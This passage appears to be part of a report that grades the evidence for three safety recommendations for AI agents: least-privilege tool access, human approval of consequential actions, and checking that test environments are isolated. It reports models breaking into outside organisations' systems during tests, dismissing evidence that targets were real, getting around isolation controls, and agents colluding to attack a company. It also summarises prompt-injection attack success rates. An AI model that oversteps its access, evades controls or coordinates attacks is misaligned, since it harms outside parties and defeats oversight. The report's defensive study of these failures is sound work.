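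A panel can reduce this burden by updating its grades more often than its recommendations. If certainty falls from low to very low but the recommendation stays the same, companies don't need to do anything. Changes to the recommendations can wait for fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, unless the current advice has become dangerous.

Advice also stays current longer if it leaves out numbers that will soon be outdated. A rule that companies may use only agents scoring above 60 per cent on Agent-SafetyBench would have banned all 16 agents tested in 2024, but in 2026 it would have allowed the agent that had nearly stopped using its tools. A limit on an agent's access doesn't depend on a score, so it can stay in force as scores change.

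Each update should begin with whether companies have to act. For example, an update might read, "No action is needed. Our advice is unchanged, but we have lowered its certainty from low to very low because the tested models are no longer in use."

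## Three agent recommendations graded from start to finish

A panel can lower a grade from low to very low only if it recorded how it reached "low", so the three worked grades below show each step. The first recommendation is to give an agent only the access its task needs, which is supported mainly by mechanism and long practice. The second is to require a person to approve an agent's consequential actions, which assumes that people check what they approve. The third is to confirm that a test environment is cut off from outside systems, which is supported by incident reports. The grades are illustrations dated 5 December 2026, not a panel's decisions. They draw on a small set of studies, and a full search could change them.

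### Give an agent only the access its task needs

Security specialists have given this advice for half a century. In a 1974 passage quoted by Seamons (2017), Jerome Saltzer wrote that every program and privileged user "should operate using the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". The principle is usually also credited to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which is a tutorial rather than an experiment.

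Long experience also shows that organisations rarely follow the principle. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs on a code-hosting site) had more access than they needed.

Agents don't reliably limit themselves either. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. Any of the six tools could do the job, but three had much broader powers. Six of the 11 models used a broad tool in more than 30 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 cases, but used one in another 35 after two narrow tools failed with temporary errors. Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped less after such failures. This is a good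 reason to enforce limits outside the model, though it doesn't show how much harm the limits prevent.

The claim to grade is that limiting an office agent to the tools each task needs lowers the share of hidden-instruction attacks that succeed, compared with leaving every tool available. In these attacks, someone plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The claim covers agents on sale in December 2026. The panel would class both successful attacks and lost work as critical outcomes.

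Most of the direct evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, messaging and office work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) replayed old GPT-4o logs and calculated which actions a list of permitted tools would have blocked. It also rescored AgentDojo's own tool filter, which had run live. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) tested a live system that authorises every action separately. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) used a different benchmark to test a system that assigns planning, approval, execution and auditing to separate components.

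| Test | Successful attacks, without → with limits | Cost to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit, tool list, GPT-4o | 45.7% → 10.2% | Blocks an action in 16.2% of tasks |
| AgentDojo's tool filter, GPT-4o | 45.7% → 6.5% | None (completion 67.1% → 69.7%) |
| Suresh and Gao, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | Completion falls 3.1 points |
| Suresh and Gao, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | Completion falls 7.2 points |
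| Jing | 98.3% → 7.7% | Wrongly refuses 11.1% |

The drawbacks vary much more than the benefits. In *NOMOS* (2026), correcting one rule for a simulated Slack workspace cut successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent. Researchers also measure the drawbacks in different ways. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria, and recommends counting false refusals, delay and the burden on users along with the attacks prevented.

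Nobody knows how often current agents would fall for these attacks without limits. Shavit tried 20 live attacks on GPT-5.2 and none succeeded, so his test couldn't show whether a safeguard would lower the success rate. But in Suresh and Gao's tests, a third of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.2 had been equally vulnerable, the chance of 20 independent attacks all failing would have been about 1 in 3,000. One possible explanation for the difference is that Suresh and Gao set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to none.

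Results from other tests differ just as widely. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports average success rates of 79 and 91 per cent for carefully crafted attacks on two types of agent. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a test it commissioned, in which all 720 attempts failed against three newer Claude models. Those models had another safeguard switched on.

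Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access controls, interviewed 205 security leaders for a survey. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, 76 per cent of organisations with over-privileged AI had incidents, compared with 17 per cent of those that enforced least privilege. But firms that limit access probably take other precautions too, and the respondents judged their own permissions and incidents.

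The rates also seem to include suspected incidents. InfoQ (2026) reports that 59 per cent of respondents had experienced an AI-related incident or strongly suspected one. If the over-privileged group is the 70 per cent who said their AI had more access than a human would get, the two rates average 58 per cent across all respondents, close to that figure. The survey starts at low and loses a level for risk of bias, which rules out raising it for a large effect, so it adds nothing to the benchmark evidence.

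| Judgement | Fewer successful attacks | Little ordinary work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High: same agent and tasks, with and without limits | High, for the same reason |
| Risk of bias | No change: replay assumes that a blocked agent gives up, but the live tests agree | No change |
| Inconsistency | No change: attacks fell wherever any had succeeded | Down one: the cost ranges from nothing to most of the work |
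| Indirectness | Down two: simulated tools, fixed attacks, older models, and extra checks in some systems | Down two, mostly for the same reasons |
| Imprecision | No change: the falls are large | No change |
| Publication bias | No change, though inventors ran most of the tests | No change |
| Reasons to rate up | None | None |
| Certainty | Low | Very low |

The overall certainty is very low because lost work is a critical outcome. The advice to limit an agent to the tools each task needs should therefore be conditional. It should apply if someone can list those tools in advance and the agent can ask for more. Listing the tools can be difficult. In Shavit's test, a language model wrote the lists, and at least 15 per cent of ordinary tasks needed a tool it had left out.

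A strong recommendation to remove permissions is reasonable when an agent's logs show that it never uses them. Removing them has almost no downside, and an engineer can confirm that the agent no longer has them. This fits GRADE's exception for cases where the options appear to have similar benefits but one is clearly safer.

Another grader might reasonably refuse to grade the advice. Nobody would tell a company to give its agents access they don't need, so the advice passes the test for a good practice statement. But a company has to predict what access each task needs, and it can be wrong. If the panel adopted that grader's view, an auditor could treat any extra permission as a failure, and nearly all of those GitHub workflows would fail.

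The grade expires on 5 June 2027. A live comparison using current agents from several developers, with attackers who know about the limits, could raise the rating for attacks. If agents without limits also resisted those attackers, the panel should retire the claim about hidden instructions. The separate claim that limits reduce the damage from an agent's own mistakes might still hold.

### Have a person approve consequential actions

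GovTech advises human approval for "any high-impact or irreversible actions". LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which lists the controls in the June version of Singapore's framework, gives similar advice. It also warns that constant approval requests lead to alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily.

The best usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before running a command. Flowhat (2026) reported in March that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave a figure of 97 per cent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

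An approval rate, however high, can't show how carefully people check requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 99.9 per cent. To find out what reviewers miss, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous.

Anthropic ran such a test. According to Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue matters, but it can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Hightower (2026) gives the same overall figure, but both articles describe one study, so a grader should count it once.

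An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. This result is useful for comparing approval with another safeguard, but the recommendation is based on comparing approval with no check. A company choosing between approval and the classifier would also need the classifier's false-alarm rate, since a program that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command.

Suppose the panel decides in advance that approval is worth relying on if people stop at least half of the harmful actions. The test result is far below that, so the panel rates how certain it is that people stop fewer than half. It also rates the claim that approval slows work. The evidence for that claim is Anthropic's report that business customers using auto mode, which replaces most approvals with the classifier, submit about 25 per cent more code changes.

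| Judgement | People stop fewer than half of harmful actions | Approval slows work |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High: without a reviewer, nobody would stop any | Low: customers chose whether to use auto mode |
| Risk of bias | No change: Anthropic's interest in the result isn't enough by itself | Down one: productive teams may adopt auto mode sooner |
| Inconsistency | No change: there is only one study | No change |
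| Indirectness | Down two: testers in place of responsible staff, and routine commands in place of rare, consequential actions | No further change possible |
| Imprecision | No change | No further change possible |
| Publication bias | No change, but no independent test exists to compare | No further change possible |
| Reasons to rate up | None | None |
| Certainty | Low | Very low |

The imprecision judgement allows for each tester having made many decisions. Even if the 1,053 decisions were worth only 20 independent ones, three of which stopped the command, the upper limit would be about 38 per cent, still below half.

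The overall certainty is very low if the panel counts delay as critical. The recommendation should be a conditional one, to consider human approval for actions that the company can't undo if reviewers get few enough requests to read each one. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests a year, ten of them harmful, and each review takes a minute. At the catch rate in Anthropic's test, reviewers would spend 167 hours to stop one or two harmful requests. If they reviewed only the 200 irreversible requests, eight of them harmful, and caught half of the harmful ones, they would stop four in just over three hours.

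Nobody has shown that people would catch half, though one finding weakly suggests that they look harder at larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. But they may reject plans for being poor rather than dangerous.

The Singaporean framework suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. These records can reveal a reviewer who approves every request within a second, but a slow reviewer may still miss dangerous ones. A company should occasionally add harmless fake requests that look dangerous and count how many its reviewers stop.

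Another grader could object that Anthropic's test doesn't apply to this recommendation, because a finance manager who approves one large payment a day has little in common with a tester clicking through 50 commands. This grader would write "expert judgement only" instead of giving a certainty rating. Both graders would tell companies to "consider" approval, but only the first would warn them against relying on it as their main safeguard. The second would leave that question open until someone tested finance managers.

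The grade can stand until 5 December 2027, because people's attention doesn't change with each new model. The panel should reopen it sooner if developers substantially change how agents present their requests. The most useful new study would mix fake harmful payment requests with real requests, and give some finance staff five requests a day and others fifty. If the staff who got five a day caught more than half of the fake requests, the panel should reverse its conclusion for reviewers with that workload.

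### Confirm that a test environment is cut off

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. That review missed some records, and a later one found a fourth incident.

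Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company believes none of the four cases would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

These few cases show that a test can harm outsiders. They also show that the open connection was necessary for that harm, because an agent can't reach an outside system without a route to it.

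The open connection was only part of the cause. Anthropic initially thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, but in September it concluded that the models had also dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. This conclusion matters a great deal for advice about training models but very little for advice about isolation, because the incidents couldn't have happened without the open connection.

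Four cases can't show how often this happens. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed, but that isn't the risk from an open connection, because the total doesn't separate out the runs that had one. All four incidents also occurred in environments built by the same outside partner, so they may largely stem from a single mistake.

They also cannot show how much of the overall problem a check would solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that got around the controls meant to isolate them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security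 efforts* (2026) reports that the testers in the UK AI Security Institute's incident had given the model internet access on purpose. A check for connections left open by mistake would therefore have helped in four of these six incidents, but it addresses only one of three causes.

A grader should also look at who investigated. Anthropic examined its own models, although it has since given METR access for an independent review. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its team spent only six days on site, relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and let OpenAI remove non-public information. These limits cast more doubt on conclusions about why the agents acted than on the fact that they reached outside systems.

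| Judgement | A check prevents break-ins through connections left open by mistake | A check at least halves all break-ins during agent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High: such a break-in can't happen without the connection | Very low: case reports with no comparison |
| Risk of bias | No change: the companies' accounts may be incomplete, but the open connection isn't in dispute | No further change possible |
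| Inconsistency | No change | No further change possible |
| Indirectness | Down one: nobody has measured how reliably such checks find open connections | No further change possible |
| Imprecision | No change: the claim isn't about frequency | No further change possible |
| Publication bias | No change: undisclosed incidents wouldn't weaken the claim | No further change possible |
| Reasons to rate up | None | None |
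| Certainty | Moderate | Very low |

The first claim is enough to support a strong recommendation, because a check is a small burden compared with the harm from a break-in. A panel could write: "Before testing an agent that can attack computer systems, confirm that it can't reach any system outside the test." A test that deliberately includes internet access would need separate advice.

The recommendation shouldn't imply that a single check is enough. OpenAI's agents got around the controls it had in place, so someone also has to watch the test while it runs. Anthropic now asks its partners to have controls in place and to watch the test, and also to have the model look for ways out under close supervision before the real test begins.

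Another grader might start the first claim at very low as well, because it is too easy to say afterwards what a check would have found. If a check takes an hour, the panel could still make a strong recommendation under GRADE's exception for possible catastrophic harm, because skipping the check would save little. If a proper check took a month, the second grader would probably make the recommendation conditional, while the first might keep it strong.

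The grade expires on 5 December 2027, but each check is valid only until someone changes the environment. A break-in through an open connection that a check missed would be a reason to lower the grade. The grade could rise to high if several laboratories deliberately opened connections and recorded how many their checks found.

### A one-page template

A panel should fill in one copy for each recommendation.

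| Item | What to write |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Who should do what, and in which circumstances |
| Claim | The agents, the measure, the alternative, the outcome and the smallest difference that matters |
| Outcomes | Benefits and at least one drawback, with the critical ones marked before anyone sees results |
| Search | Where the panel looked, and the date |
| Evidence for each outcome | Comparisons, field records, incidents, experts' observations or mechanism; the number of independent cases; who ran and paid for each study |
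| Versions | Exact models, tools, tests and settings |
| Untested links | Steps between the measure and the outcome that nobody has tested |
| Starting level | High, low or very low, with the reason |
| Risk of bias | Levels deducted, with the reason |
| Inconsistency | Levels deducted, with the reason |
| Indirectness | Levels deducted, with the reason |
| Imprecision | Levels deducted, with the reason |
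| Publication bias | Levels deducted, with the reason |
| Reasons to rate up | Levels added, with the reason |
| Certainty | One rating per outcome, then the lowest among the critical outcomes |
| Second grader | The independent rating, the main disagreement and how it would change the advice |
| Strength | Strong, conditional, "consider" or no recommendation, with any conditions |
| Exception | The GRADE situation that justifies strong advice on low or very low certainty, if any |
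| Expiry | A date, and the events that would reopen the grade sooner |
| Finding that would change the grade | The study or incident, and which way it would move the rating |
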